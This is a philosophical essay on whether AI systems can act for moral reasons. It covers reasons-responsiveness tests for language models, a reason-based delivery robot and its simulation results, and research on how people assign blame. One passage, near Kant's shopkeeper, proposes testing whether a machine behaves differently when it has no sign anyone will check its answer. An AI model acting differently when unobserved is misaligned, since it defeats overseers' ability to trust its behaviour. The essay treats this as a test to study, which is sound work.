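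Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander, or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He must recognise the injury as morally relevant, treat it as counting against the quick way, and be able to change what he does because of it. People often do these things with the help of their feelings, but we can also recognise that something violates someone's rights by applying a definition. She thinks it does not matter how an agent gets the relevant information.

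She uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to describe moral understanding. Someone who understands why a lie was wrong can follow an explanation of why, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

Purves and colleagues say that a machine can't have the attitude involved in taking something as a reason, or even belief-like attitudes. Semler disagrees, because she thinks that none of the most popular theories of belief require consciousness. Their other objection is that nobody can write down the rules of morality. Semler replies that this is a problem for machines that follow rules somebody wrote down, but that a nonconscious agent need not work like that. Language models mostly don't, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2015.

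Semler disagrees with Véliz about whether something that can't feel can value anything. Semler says that a system acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps the stranger. Véliz would deny that the system wants anything. She could grant that Thea feels nothing when she wants a pen, but say that Thea wants it only because of other things she does care about. Semler anticipates this objection and answers that Thea wants the pen because she wants to share what she knows, and that this desire need not have any particular feel either.

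But Thea is conscious, and she has enjoyed some things and suffered from others. The example shows that a conscious person can have a desire she does not feel, but it does not show that something that has never felt anything can have desires. Véliz's view has a similar problem, because all her examples of valuing come from conscious beings. We would expect feeling to accompany valuing in them whether or not valuing requires it.

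Psychopaths might seem to provide better evidence, because they reason well but lack remorse and sympathy. Véliz thinks they cannot appreciate morality, which suggests that intelligence without moral feeling is not enough to appreciate it. Semler replies that they may be bad moral agents who understand what they ought to do but don't do it. Purves and colleagues side with Véliz but admit that the data also support the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them. Even if psychopaths did lack moral understanding, this would show only that *human beings* need moral feelings to acquire it.

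Graff sides with the sceptics, arguing that we can't attribute motivating reasons to AI systems on either of the main accounts of such reasons, and that it is therefore misleading to explain what the systems do by giving "their" reasons. Many philosophers would agree that if the delivery robot has no beliefs, it has no motivating reasons, since both sides of the debate over whether Othello's reason was his belief or what he believed assume that he believed something. But on Semler's account of belief, the robot might have beliefs.

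### The capacity for a conception of the good

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could in principle have both of John Rawls's "moral powers" without feeling anything. The first power is the capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. According to Rawls, anyone with both powers counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice.

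If so, it could presumably act for reasons, since someone who acts *from* fair terms does more than happen to comply with them. They do not think current AI systems have the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless somebody deliberately builds them in, which they think may soon be possible.

They and Véliz directly disagree about the second power. Véliz says that to have a conception of the good, we need a feel for what leads to pleasure, meaningfulness and satisfaction. This seems true of most people's conceptions of the good, since someone who had never enjoyed anything would find it hard to plan a life. But people also devote themselves to mathematics or to preserving a language, and would continue even if it brought them little pleasure. A system might be able to pursue such a thing as its own aim, and revise its view of how to go about it, without feeling anything.

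Howells-Whitaker and Lazar probably can't settle this dispute, because Rawls designed his conception of the person to avoid contested claims about the mind. This is why they think adding a sentience requirement to it would be a mistake. But Véliz can accept that politics should not depend on her theory of valuing and still think the theory is true. A society could treat an AI system as a person without deciding whether the system really cared about anything.

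### Changing one fact

In the philosophy of responsibility, *reasons-responsiveness* is the capacity to recognise reasons and adjust one's conduct to them. The standard account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), applies the term to the mechanism that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation. We test whether someone was responsive to reasons when they acted by imagining the same mechanism at work in a case where there was sufficient reason to do something else.

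Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons, which they call *receptivity*, from acting on them, which they call *reactivity*. For an agent to be responsible, the mechanism that produces its action must be regularly receptive, meaning that the agent recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that other people can understand. But the mechanism need only be weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. This lower standard allows weak-willed people, who often see what they ought to do and don't do it, to be responsible.

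This definition already relies on the idea of doing something *for a reason*, so we can't use it alone to determine whether a machine does that. But it suggests a test in which we change a morally relevant fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system behaves differently. Semler requires something similar of a moral agent. Someone dividing money between two people, for example, should change her decision if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other.

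We can try this with the language model by sending it the same recipe request without mentioning the allergy. If it still avoids nuts, perhaps it was going to suggest a lemon cake anyway, and the allergy made no difference. If it now suggests an almond cake, we have evidence that the allergy did make a difference. We should repeat the test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same request. We should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the guest's name, and check that this has no effect.

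This is useful evidence, but a smoke detector can pass the same kind of test. If we remove the smoke and change nothing else, the detector stays silent. To tell whether something responds to a danger or to a sign of it, we need a case where only one is present. Burnt toast sets off the detector when there is no danger, so the detector responds to the particles.

Véliz makes a similar point about machines that follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might try to stop a machine from hurting people by telling it not to make them cry, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of. Graff also thinks we can't trust AI systems to respond to what matters morally across a wide range of situations, because they lack the skill of *seeing* what matters, a skill that can't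 be reduced to rules. But Graff thinks such systems may be feasible in limited domains.

The language model might be responding only to the word "allergic", so we should test it on harder cases. We could say instead that the guest's throat swelled up the last time he ate marzipan. We could also mention the allergy but add that this guest has cancelled, which should make almonds acceptable again. If the model gets both cases right, it is hard to believe that it is relying on one word. A mistake would not show that it never responds to reasons, since people also miss things. But we can't assume that a system that handles nut allergies well will handle other dangers equally well.

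Even a model that passes many of these tests might not satisfy Raz's nexus. The tests show that the model's answer depends on the allergy, but how quickly Raz hands over his book may also depend on the air pressure, and he isn't acting on that. For the allergy to be the model's reason, the model would have to recognise that it counts against almonds, and this recognition would have to guide what the model writes. The tests do not directly show that the allergy affects the answer in this way.

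The test with the cancelled guest gives some evidence of recognition. The pressure would slow Raz down whether or not he thought it mattered, whereas a model that reverts to almonds when the guest cancels seems to be tracking what the allergy has to do with the cake. But the model could still be recognising the wrong thing as a reason. Kant's shopkeeper would also pass many tests, because he gives each customer the right change whatever they buy. We would find him out by changing whether anyone could discover that he had cheated. Similarly, we could change whether a machine has any sign that someone will check its answer.

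How much these tests can prove depends on the earlier dispute. A zombie by definition behaves just as we do, so it would pass every test that a human being could pass. For Véliz, then, tests alone could not show that a system acts for moral reasons; we would also need evidence that it could feel. Semler does not require that evidence. A system would meet her conditions if it noticed what mattered, treated it as a reason and adjusted its conduct, and passing good tests is evidence of all three.

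Judging by examples like these, the smoke detector does not seem to act for reasons, because its response does not change when smoke stops being a sign of danger. The delivery robot might act for a narrow range of reasons if it can tell a child from a rolling ball and respond differently to each, though someone who thinks that acting for reasons requires beliefs will want to know more about its inner workings. The case for the language model is stronger, but we would need to know how the allergy affects its answer, not just that it does.

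### Answering for what it did

Even if the delivery robot stopped for a reason, it might not be answerable for stopping. A small child can keep a promise because she promised, but if she breaks it, we do not hold her to account as we would an adult. Fischer and Ravizza likewise think that responsiveness to reasons is not enough for responsibility. They think the mechanism that produces the action must also be the agent's own, which requires people to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame for what results from it.

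Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a machine could deserve praise only if it *endorsed* moral rules, which requires the ability to reflect on its own beliefs and motives and decide whether they are good reasons to act. He leaves open whether this requires consciousness. But a machine that can endorse a rule can also refuse to, and if it noticed that our moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, it might stop following them. So engineers who want a praiseworthy machine would have to accept less certainty that it will behave well.

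This seems right about endorsement, but it doesn't show that a praiseworthy agent must be likely to act badly. Some people can see how they could cheat a friend but would never seriously consider it, and we don't admire them less for that.

Other conditions concern what happens after the action. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, and that to be useful they will need to interpret human expressions of blame and respond properly. A robot that changed its conduct when blamed would have one of the abilities that make blame worthwhile. Véliz would say that the robot is still not answerable, since punishing something that feels nothing would be a mere show. Semler agrees that there may be no point in praising a nonconscious agent to make it happy, but thinks such an agent could still be praiseworthy.

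Véliz also has a practical worry that if we treat algorithms as responsible, the people who design and use them may escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court, but it does not show that no algorithm could be responsible. The worry also rests on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. But when a lorry driver causes an accident because his employer made him work for twenty hours, we can blame both.

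With current systems, the makers and users are clearly the ones to ask. If the model suggests an almond cake despite the warning and the guest falls ill, he can complain to the model's provider, and perhaps to the host, who could have read the recipe. He could also complain to the model, which would probably apologise. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the two moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a complete life, whereas a running copy of a language model may last only a few minutes. By the time the guest was well enough to complain, the copy that suggested the cake might no longer be running, and the copy that apologised might have no record of the recipe.

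## What follows from building a machine to decide by normative reasons?

We have to infer which considerations influence a language model's answers from the answers themselves. Engineers could instead build a machine that stores its reasons in a form we can read and acts on them. Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), does this for a simulated delivery robot. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) had already described the design formally in a paper with the same main title as Markovits's, *Acting for the Right Reasons*.

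The robot is a *reason-based agent*, a machine that derives its obligations from represented normative reasons and acts on them. Part of its appeal is that its designers need not first decide which ethical theory is true. People often have no settled theory, but they can still see that someone's drowning is a reason to help. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Dargasz thinks that using rewards to teach morality commits engineers to judging actions by their consequences, and that programming a fixed set of rules commits them to an ethics of rules.

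### The bridge

The robot has to carry a parcel across a river by a narrow bridge. Its world is a small grid, and at each step it can move one square, wait, or pull someone out of the water. People also use the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the river if it walks into them. Others fall in from the bank. Nobody can get out without the robot's help, and people left in the water drown.

Two facts matter morally in this world: that someone is on the bridge (B), and that someone is drowning (D). The trained robot has a default rule for each, of the kind Horty uses:

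- δ₁: B → C. If someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off it.
- δ₂: D → R. If someone is drowning, rescue them.

It also has a priority, δ₁ < δ₂, so the rescue rule wins when the robot can't comply with both.

At each step, the simulation supplies the facts, and the robot works out which rules they trigger and which moves would comply with each rule. Not pushing people is a constraint that usually leaves several moves open, so a filter removes the dangerous ones and the robot continues its delivery. Rescuing someone is a goal, so a neural network trained for rescues chooses the next move instead.

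Suppose the robot is directly north of someone on the bridge, and someone else is drowning near the south bank. The first rule permits every move except going south, but the rescue network picks south. The robot therefore adds to its information that it cannot comply with both rules. The second rule then defeats the first, and the robot goes south, possibly knocking the person on the bridge into the river.

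| Facts | Binding rules | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Delivers the parcel |
| B | δ₁ | Delivers the parcel without moves that would push someone |
| D | δ₂ | Goes to the rescue |
| B and D, compatible | Both | Goes to the rescue without pushing anyone |
| B and D, in conflict | δ₂ | Goes to the rescue, even if this pushes someone in |

Many people would reject this priority. Dargasz defends it only by assuming that whoever sets it cannot tell how long the drowning person has left, or how likely a collision is to push the other person into the water.

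### Learning from a judge

The robot starts without any rules. A *moral judge*, who could be one person or a group, watches it and, when it violates a duty, tells it what it should have done and which fact was the reason. For example, if the robot walks past a drowning person, the judge might say that it should have rescued them because they were drowning, and the robot would add the rule δ₂.

Later the robot may have both rules but no priority between them. When they conflict, there are two stable sets of rules, and it picks one at random. If it picks the rule against pushing, δ₁, and the judge objects, it ranks δ₂ above δ₁ from then on, without needing a new rule.

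This is much like how people correct each other, but the robot draws a very general conclusion from a single case. It ranks the judge's reason above every rule it was following at the time, including any that had nothing to do with the mistake. The procedure also only adds rankings and never removes them. If the judge wanted the opposite priority on another day, because the person in the water was holding on to a buoy, the robot would end up with each rule ranked above the other. The judge could avoid this with a more specific rule about people with buoys, but then somebody would have to give the robot a way to detect buoys.

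In the experiments, the judge was a program that already contained both rules and the priority. So the experiments can show that the robot is able to learn rules from a judge, but not that human judges would teach it good ones.

### The experiments

Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each, and used 30,000 random positions to train the network that detects the risk of pushing someone. The robot then spent 100 episodes with the judge and learned both rules and which one takes priority. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered every parcel. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue each time. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same number in which it detected a conflict between its duties.

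She compared it with an agent trained by *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. This agent received separate rewards for delivering the parcel, for rescuing people and for not pushing them, combined into a single total. A method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the best strategy never sacrifices them for the parcel. After 30,000 training episodes, this agent also delivered every parcel in 1,000 runs. Someone fell into the water in 874 of those runs, and the agent made 874 rescues without pushing anyone.

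Both agents made a rescue whenever someone needed one, so the multi-objective agent's larger number of rescues doesn't show that it was more reliable. It had learned where a person walking along the south bank would fall in, and it waited there before delivering its parcel. The reason-based robot had often finished its delivery before the fall.

The difference in pushes matters more. When someone was in the way, the multi-objective agent waited for them to move on and still reached the drowning person in time. The reason-based robot could probably have done the same, so most or all of its 44 pushes seem unnecessary. Part of the problem is that the design counts only the rescue network's chosen move as complying with the duty to rescue, and that network learned to be as quick as possible. If any route that arrived in time had counted, there might have been no conflict.

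The reason-based robot was easier to repair than the multi-objective agent. In a world with two bridges, it made 536 rescues in the 537 runs where someone was in the water. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, it made only 99 in 396 runs, because it kept heading for the old place. It performed well again after she replaced only the rescue network. The same change reduced the multi-objective agent from 877 rescues in 877 runs to 61 in 791, and she had to recalculate its weights and retrain it from scratch. Neither agent adapted to the change on its own, though she notes that training in more varied worlds might have prevented the failures.

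### Chances and consequences

Dargasz says one problem with her framework is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. One of her experiments shows how much this can matter. She placed the robot in the conflict described above 1,000 times, with an even chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. The robot's rules and their priority stayed the same throughout. When the drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the robot made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people in. When the chance was 30 per cent, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450 people in.

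In the second version, the robot pushed people into the river more often than it completed a rescue. It is hard to believe that rescuing should come first regardless of how often each happens. Dargasz replies that the priority is still sound for a judge who does not know those frequencies. Her reply resembles the perspectivist's defence of someone who flips a light switch without knowing that it will burn their neighbour. She also sees an advantage in the judge's ignorance, since a priority chosen without knowing the details of one simulation is more likely to suit others.

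But a judge who has seen the results of 1,000 runs no longer has this excuse. Dargasz accepts that in the real world such results, and signs such as whether the person in the water is calm or struggling, arguably should influence the judge. She leaves open how far the odds must change before the priority should change.

The robot could take account of the odds if someone set a threshold, such as a 20 per cent chance of drowning, and crossing it triggered a different rule. But to set the threshold correctly, someone would have to weigh one risk against the other, because the ranking of rules records the result of that weighing and can't replace it.

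Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a related objection to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who put moral values in a fixed order. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The objection seems to apply to Dargasz's robot too, since its order is also fixed. A reason-based agent need not have this defect, because Horty also lets further rules settle the order.

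The robot also puts every moral duty before its delivery, however little is at stake. In another simulation, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could take a slightly longer route and drop off the parcel on the way, which Dargasz thinks is probably permissible. Instead, both it and the multi-objective agent take the shortest route to the person.

### What the stored reasons explain

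Dargasz's main philosophical claim is that "having insight into the agent's normative reasoning enables *moral judgment*". She argues that the robot is bound to act on its reasons, so whether its behaviour is justifiable depends on whether its reasoning is sound. We can check the reasoning because she has built a display of the facts that hold, the duties the robot derives from them and the ranking of its rules.

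When everything works, this seems right. Suppose the robot pushes someone off the bridge, and the display shows that someone else was drowning and that the rescue rule defeated the other rule. We know that the robot did not push them to deliver its parcel sooner, and if we think the priority is wrong, we know what to change. With the multi-objective agent, we would know only that it had estimated a higher total reward for that move. We also don't have to worry that the displayed reasons were invented afterwards, as we might with a language model's account of itself, because the displayed rules are the ones that selected the duty.

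But the robot relies on neural networks to get from the duty to the movement, and the display doesn't show what they have learned. In one simulation, a person permanently blocked the left of two bridges, and the robot learned to use the right one. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge without retraining the robot. In 1,000 runs, the robot delivered every parcel and pushed the person off the bridge 438 times, without detecting a conflict. The network meant to detect dangerous moves had learned only about the left bridge.

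If the robot had the rule against pushing, the display would presumably have shown correctly during those runs that someone was on the bridge and that the robot must not push them. The stored reason would not have explained the push or given us any warning of it. Similarly, when people began falling in at a new place, the robot derived the right duty but went to the wrong place. The design guarantees only that the robot makes moves its networks *classify* as complying with its duties.

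Even networks that work as intended may carry out a duty in a surprising way. By the simulated judge's standard, not pushing people meant staying off the bridge while they were on it. Training penalised the robot only for actual pushes, so it learned to follow close behind them. The standard for rescue was to help whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to whoever was nearest, who might be someone it had just pushed in. A person who read "rescue" on the display would not know how the robot chose whom to rescue.

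So we also need to test how the robot behaves. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a test for agents whose reasons we cannot read. We make helping more burdensome and see whether the agent still helps, then do the same with some morally irrelevant behaviour. We need the second part because an agent that helps however burdensome helping becomes may just be inflexible. The paper reports only the first part, so it draws no conclusion about the agents it tested. But similar tests could reveal faults in a reason-based robot's networks, as moving the person to the other bridge did.

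### A represented reason need not be a good one

Even if the networks are reliable, so that the represented reason does produce the act, that reason may be a bad one. A malicious judge could teach the robot that someone's presence on the bridge is a reason to speed up, and the robot would apply this rule as consistently as any other.

Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of justification. An action is *externally* justified if the reasons there are favour it overall, and *internally* justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall. They claim that their design restricts the agent to internally justified actions, and that ideally the agent has all the relevant reasons, so that its actions are externally justified too. But the badly taught robot has no reason to speed up, since nothing favours its doing so. It only has a rule that makes it treat a fact as a reason.

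Dargasz can accept this, because she says the robot's actions are justifiable only if its reasoning is sound. But it means that seeing the robot's reasoning shows us only what to assess, and we have to supply the standard. Similarly, a pupil's working helps a teacher mark a sum more fairly only if the teacher can do the sum.

It is also doubtful that the robot grasps any fact as a reason. It satisfies some of Raz's other conditions well. The fact that someone is drowning explains why the robot represents it, and this representation leads to the rescue. The robot also repeats its reasoning at every step, so it returns to its delivery once everyone is out of the water. But Raz also requires the agent to see the fact as a reason, and the robot has only a rule that links D to R. If the rule had linked D to leaving the scene, nothing in the robot would have counted against following it. A child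 who has learned to help people in trouble might at least ask why she should now leave them.

Dargasz writes that artificial agents "lack genuine motives in the human sense", and she does not claim that her robot is like the child. Since we normally trust people partly because of their motives, she proposes a thinner kind of trustworthiness for machines, which requires them to be reliably competent and to conform consistently to their duties. That might be all we need from a delivery robot, but it limits the moral judgements that the display can support. We can use the display to judge whether the robot's rules are good and whether they justified a rescue, but not to credit the robot with caring about the person it saved. If its rules are cruel, the people to blame are those who taught them or failed to correct them.

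### Reasons that leave a choice

A later design from the same group gives reasons a more limited role. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can surround almost any AI agent, including a language model. One module uses reasons to work out which types of action are permissible, the original agent chooses a particular action, and a guard blocks the action if it does not fit a permitted type. They argue that reason-based inferences *are* explicit justifications, and that people can therefore contest a particular reason or its priority. They treat the system as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one.

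The main example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with rules to protect private information and to follow patients' explicit wishes. A patient tells it that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant tells no one and does nothing. An adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

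The patient then sends the same message again and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule overrides privacy, but it also conflicts with the rule about following his wishes, and neither of these two rules has priority over the other. The reasoning module therefore permits either course. The language model may consider how real the danger is and how likely an intervention is to succeed, and in the example it chooses to call for help.

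This gives the probabilities a role that they lack in the bridge world, but the stored reasons then explain only why the assistant was permitted to call for help, not why it called rather than respecting the patient's wish. Bridges's wish to thank his neighbour also left open whether he would bake a cake or buy wine, but that choice was unimportant. The assistant's choice may be a matter of life and death, and the assistant makes it in the part of the system whose reasoning we can't read. The adviser could add a priority for next time, though the probabilities would then no longer affect the choice.

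Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations and are developing a full one. They still have to evaluate how well the system can use advice from real people and how good its justifications are.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Whether an inference is itself a justification depends on what we want from a justification. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey of AI research that distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, which means explaining why it was a good one. A justification may or may not describe how the system reached the decision. A reason-based agent sometimes provides both at once, as when the fact that someone was drowning both led to the rescue and made it right. But the badly taught robot could explain its decision accurately without justifying it, and if a fault in its networks led it to rescue someone, the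 rescue could have an excellent justification that did not explain it.

Knoks and Slavkovik also separate two questions about what an agent ought to do. The first is why the robot ought to rescue someone, and we can answer that the person is drowning. The second is why the drowning is a reason to rescue them, and to answer that we need a more substantial moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can give the same answer to the first question, but on the second the utilitarian might mention the bad consequences of leaving the person there, and the Kantian might mention the person's dignity.

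This supports Dargasz's hope that we can build such machines without agreeing on a theory, since people with different theories could teach the robot the same two rules. They are less likely to agree on which rule takes priority. A utilitarian would want to know the odds before deciding whether the robot should wait. Someone who thinks it is worse to push a person into a river than to let another drown would put the rules in the opposite order. The display shows which order the robot's judge chose but contains no argument for it.

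Knoks and Slavkovik think we should welcome systems that can explain and justify overall verdicts in terms of particular reasons. They complain that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification except that it maximised its reward. By this standard, Dargasz's robot improves on the multi-objective agent, even though it pushed 44 people into the river and the other agent pushed none, because we know which rule led it to push them. We would still have to question the judge to find out whether that rule should have come first.

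## How does learning an agent's reasons change the judgement of its act?

A lifeguard runs across a crowded footbridge and knocks a man into the river. The man climbs out unhurt. Suppose a judge sees this and then learns the lifeguard's reasons, and what she learns is true. (Whether we can trust what agents tell us about their reasoning is a separate question.) She might change her mind about whether the lifeguard was permitted to run, how much credit or blame he deserves, or what to expect of him and what to correct.

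If he was running to save a girl from drowning, she will probably change her mind about all three. He was permitted to run, he deserves credit, and he would do the same again, so the width of the bridge may be what needs correcting. If he mistook a girl who was playing for one who was drowning, then relative to all the facts he ought not to have run, but he is hardly to blame if the mistake was reasonable. He needs practice in telling play from drowning.

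These verdicts need not change together. Suppose a girl really was drowning, but the lifeguard ran only to knock the man in, and then rescued her because people were watching. He deserves blame, and his employer should keep him away from that man. But Thomson would say he was still permitted to run, since the girl needed him, and Scanlon would probably agree.

What a judge learns from an agent's reasons depends partly on how much she already knew about the situation. When the lifeguard says that he ran because a girl was drowning, he tells the judge both that the girl was drowning and that this was why he ran. If the judge hadn't noticed the girl, the first fact could persuade her that he was permitted to run, even if she agrees with Thomson that motives make no difference to permissibility. If she had already seen the girl, she learns only his motive, which bears on how much credit he deserves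 and on what he will do next.

### From a bad event to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people ordinarily arrive at blame. According to its *path model*, people who notice that something has violated a norm ask whether an agent caused it, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If they think it was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons. If they think it was unintentional, they consider whether the agent should have prevented it and could have. *At the Heart of Morality Lies Folk Psychology* (Guglielmo, Monroe and Malle, 2009) had already argued that blame is a structured assessment of this kind and not a raw emotional reflex.

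If someone smashes a car window on purpose, we want to know whether he was stealing the radio or freeing an overheated dog. If he smashed it by accident with a badly thrown ball, we care less about why he was playing and more about whether he could have played somewhere else.

The lifeguard ran intentionally, but unless he had a grudge against the man, he knocked him in unintentionally. On the path model, the judge should ask whether he could and should have avoided the collision. His reason for running still matters, because we expect less caution from someone who is trying to save a life. So reasons can also affect blame for unintentional harm, by changing how careful the agent had to be.

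Guglielmo and Malle (2017) tested the order of these steps in three studies where people sought information about bad events. People were most likely, and quickest, to ask about causes, then about intentions, and then about reasons or preventability, even under time pressure. In three other studies, Monroe and Malle (2017) found that people were slower to revise a judgement when new information changed whether they treated an act as intentional.

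Monroe and Malle (2019) then ran six experiments on how people revise blame. Participants read about a violation, judged how much blame the agent deserved, received new information about the causes of the event or the agent's state of mind, and judged again. This let them test a rival view. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) argues that people form an initial hypothesis of blame and then revise their standards of evidence to support it. If so, people should respond readily to information that makes the agent look worse and reluctantly to information that excuses him.

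In the first four experiments, students, internet users and members of the public raised and lowered their blame about equally, depending on what they had learned, and did not seem anchored to their first judgement. The fifth experiment found the same pattern when participants did a distracting mental task at the same time. But biases emerged in the sixth, when people judged members of an outgroup.

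*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (Malle, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible explanation. Blame burdens everyone involved, so communities expect people who blame others to support their judgements with evidence. People may face less pressure to do this when they blame an outsider.

Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a bias in the other direction. They reported a "positivity bias" in how people revise their moral impressions when new information reframes what someone has done. Part of the explanation was how far the new information led people to attribute the behaviour to external causes. This may be why learning about the drowning girl improves our judgement of the lifeguard so much, since the emergency seems to explain his behaviour better than any flaw in his character.

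It is reassuring if people respond equally to good and bad news about an agent, but they could still be giving both too much weight. To judge whether they respond correctly, we would need an independent view of how much a given reason ought to excuse, and Arpaly and Johnson King disagree about this.

There are other doubts about the path model. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman suggests that the process may run in both directions and repeat as people think about causes and what would have happened otherwise. In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, Niemi and Young (2014) discuss cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. It is hard to see how someone could end up blaming a rape victim just by asking who caused the violation and why, in the order the model sets out.

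An agent's reasons don't matter equally to every judge or in every kind of judgement. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to states of mind differs between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment. It also varies with time pressure, with whether the agent is a relative or a stranger, and with culture. For instance, people in some societies believe that we can't or shouldn't guess what is in other people's minds.

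### The chairman and the environment

According to the path model, people judge whether an act was intentional before they assign blame. But Joshua Knobe's research, which also raised a problem for double effect, suggests that moral evaluation can influence whether people judge an act intentional.

In 2003, Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme will help the environment, and does. Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of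 those who read the other story said he helped it intentionally.

This result is robust. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large project to replicate psychology findings, and found a difference at least as big as the original.

The chairman's motivating reason is profit in both stories. But Knobe later found that people are also more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits than that he helped it in order to increase profits. So whether we treat profit as his reason for affecting the environment seems to depend on whether the effect was good or bad.

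Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of how we ordinarily understand intentional action. We expect people to be at least slightly in favour of helping the environment and against harming it. Compared with this expectation, the chairman's indifference looks like willingness to do harm in the first story and a lack of interest in helping in the second.

Others deny that morality has anything to do with the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggest that people call the harm intentional to convey that the chairman is to blame, and that saying he did it *unintentionally* would sound like an excuse. A defender of Alicke's view could say that people want to blame the chairman and adjust their beliefs about his state of mind to justify the blame.

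Edouard Machery thinks the important difference is between costs and benefits. In one of his stories, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop. Most people say he intentionally pays an extra dollar if the price has gone up, but fewer than half say he intentionally gets a commemorative cup if one comes free with the drink. Neither paying the dollar nor getting the cup is morally bad. Perhaps we think of a cost as something people choose to accept for the sake of what they want, and the harm to the environment looks like a cost.

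Guglielmo and Malle think Knobe's result came partly from the questions he asked. When they let people choose between several descriptions of what the chairman did, hardly anyone said that he intentionally harmed the environment. People preferred to say that he intentionally adopted a programme he *knew* would harm it. This fits Davidson's view that an action is intentional only under some descriptions.

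*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* gives some further evidence that wording matters. When the stories described the agent's state of mind, people rated a human as acting more intentionally and as more responsible if the consequences were bad. For a robot, bad consequences raised only the responsibility ratings. But when the experimenters removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intentionality and gave more praise to both agents for good consequences. The suggested explanation is that people are charitable unless a story mentions a culpable state of mind. The chairman's remark that he doesn't care could therefore explain much of the result in Knobe's experiment.

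It is hard to choose between these explanations, and more than one may be right. But they can all fit the same account of what the chairman knew and wanted. So if a judge worries that her disapproval is affecting her view of whether someone acted intentionally, she can ask instead what he foresaw, what he was aiming at, and what would have made him stop. She can answer these questions without using the word "intentionally", though she may still disapprove of him as much as before.

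### Machines that give their reasons

People judge robots and human beings by somewhat different standards, even when both do the same thing. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about an agent who could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants generally thought the sacrifice permissible, but blamed a human being more for making it than for doing nothing. They expected a robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than a human being if it didn't.

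People do not always want robots to save the greater number. In *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023), a study of rescue dilemmas, people thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. Judgements of humans and of robots differed most when the decision violated a norm.

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) applied the comparison to war in *AI in the Sky*. In three studies, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to decide whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound. Firing would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, and 51 per cent about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80 per cent thought the agent should fire, whichever kind of agent it was. But the pattern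 of blame differed between the pilot and the machines. This seems to be because people saw the pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify what he did, and were less ready to see the machines this way.

If this is right, people who don't know an agent's reasons may assume some, and assume better ones for humans than for machines. A drone that gave its reasons might then benefit more than a pilot who gave the same ones. But a judge ought to treat the pilot and the drone differently only if their situations differ. If the drone, like the pilot, had orders to fire, those orders should count equally in judging whether firing was permissible, though they might not in judging how much each was to blame.

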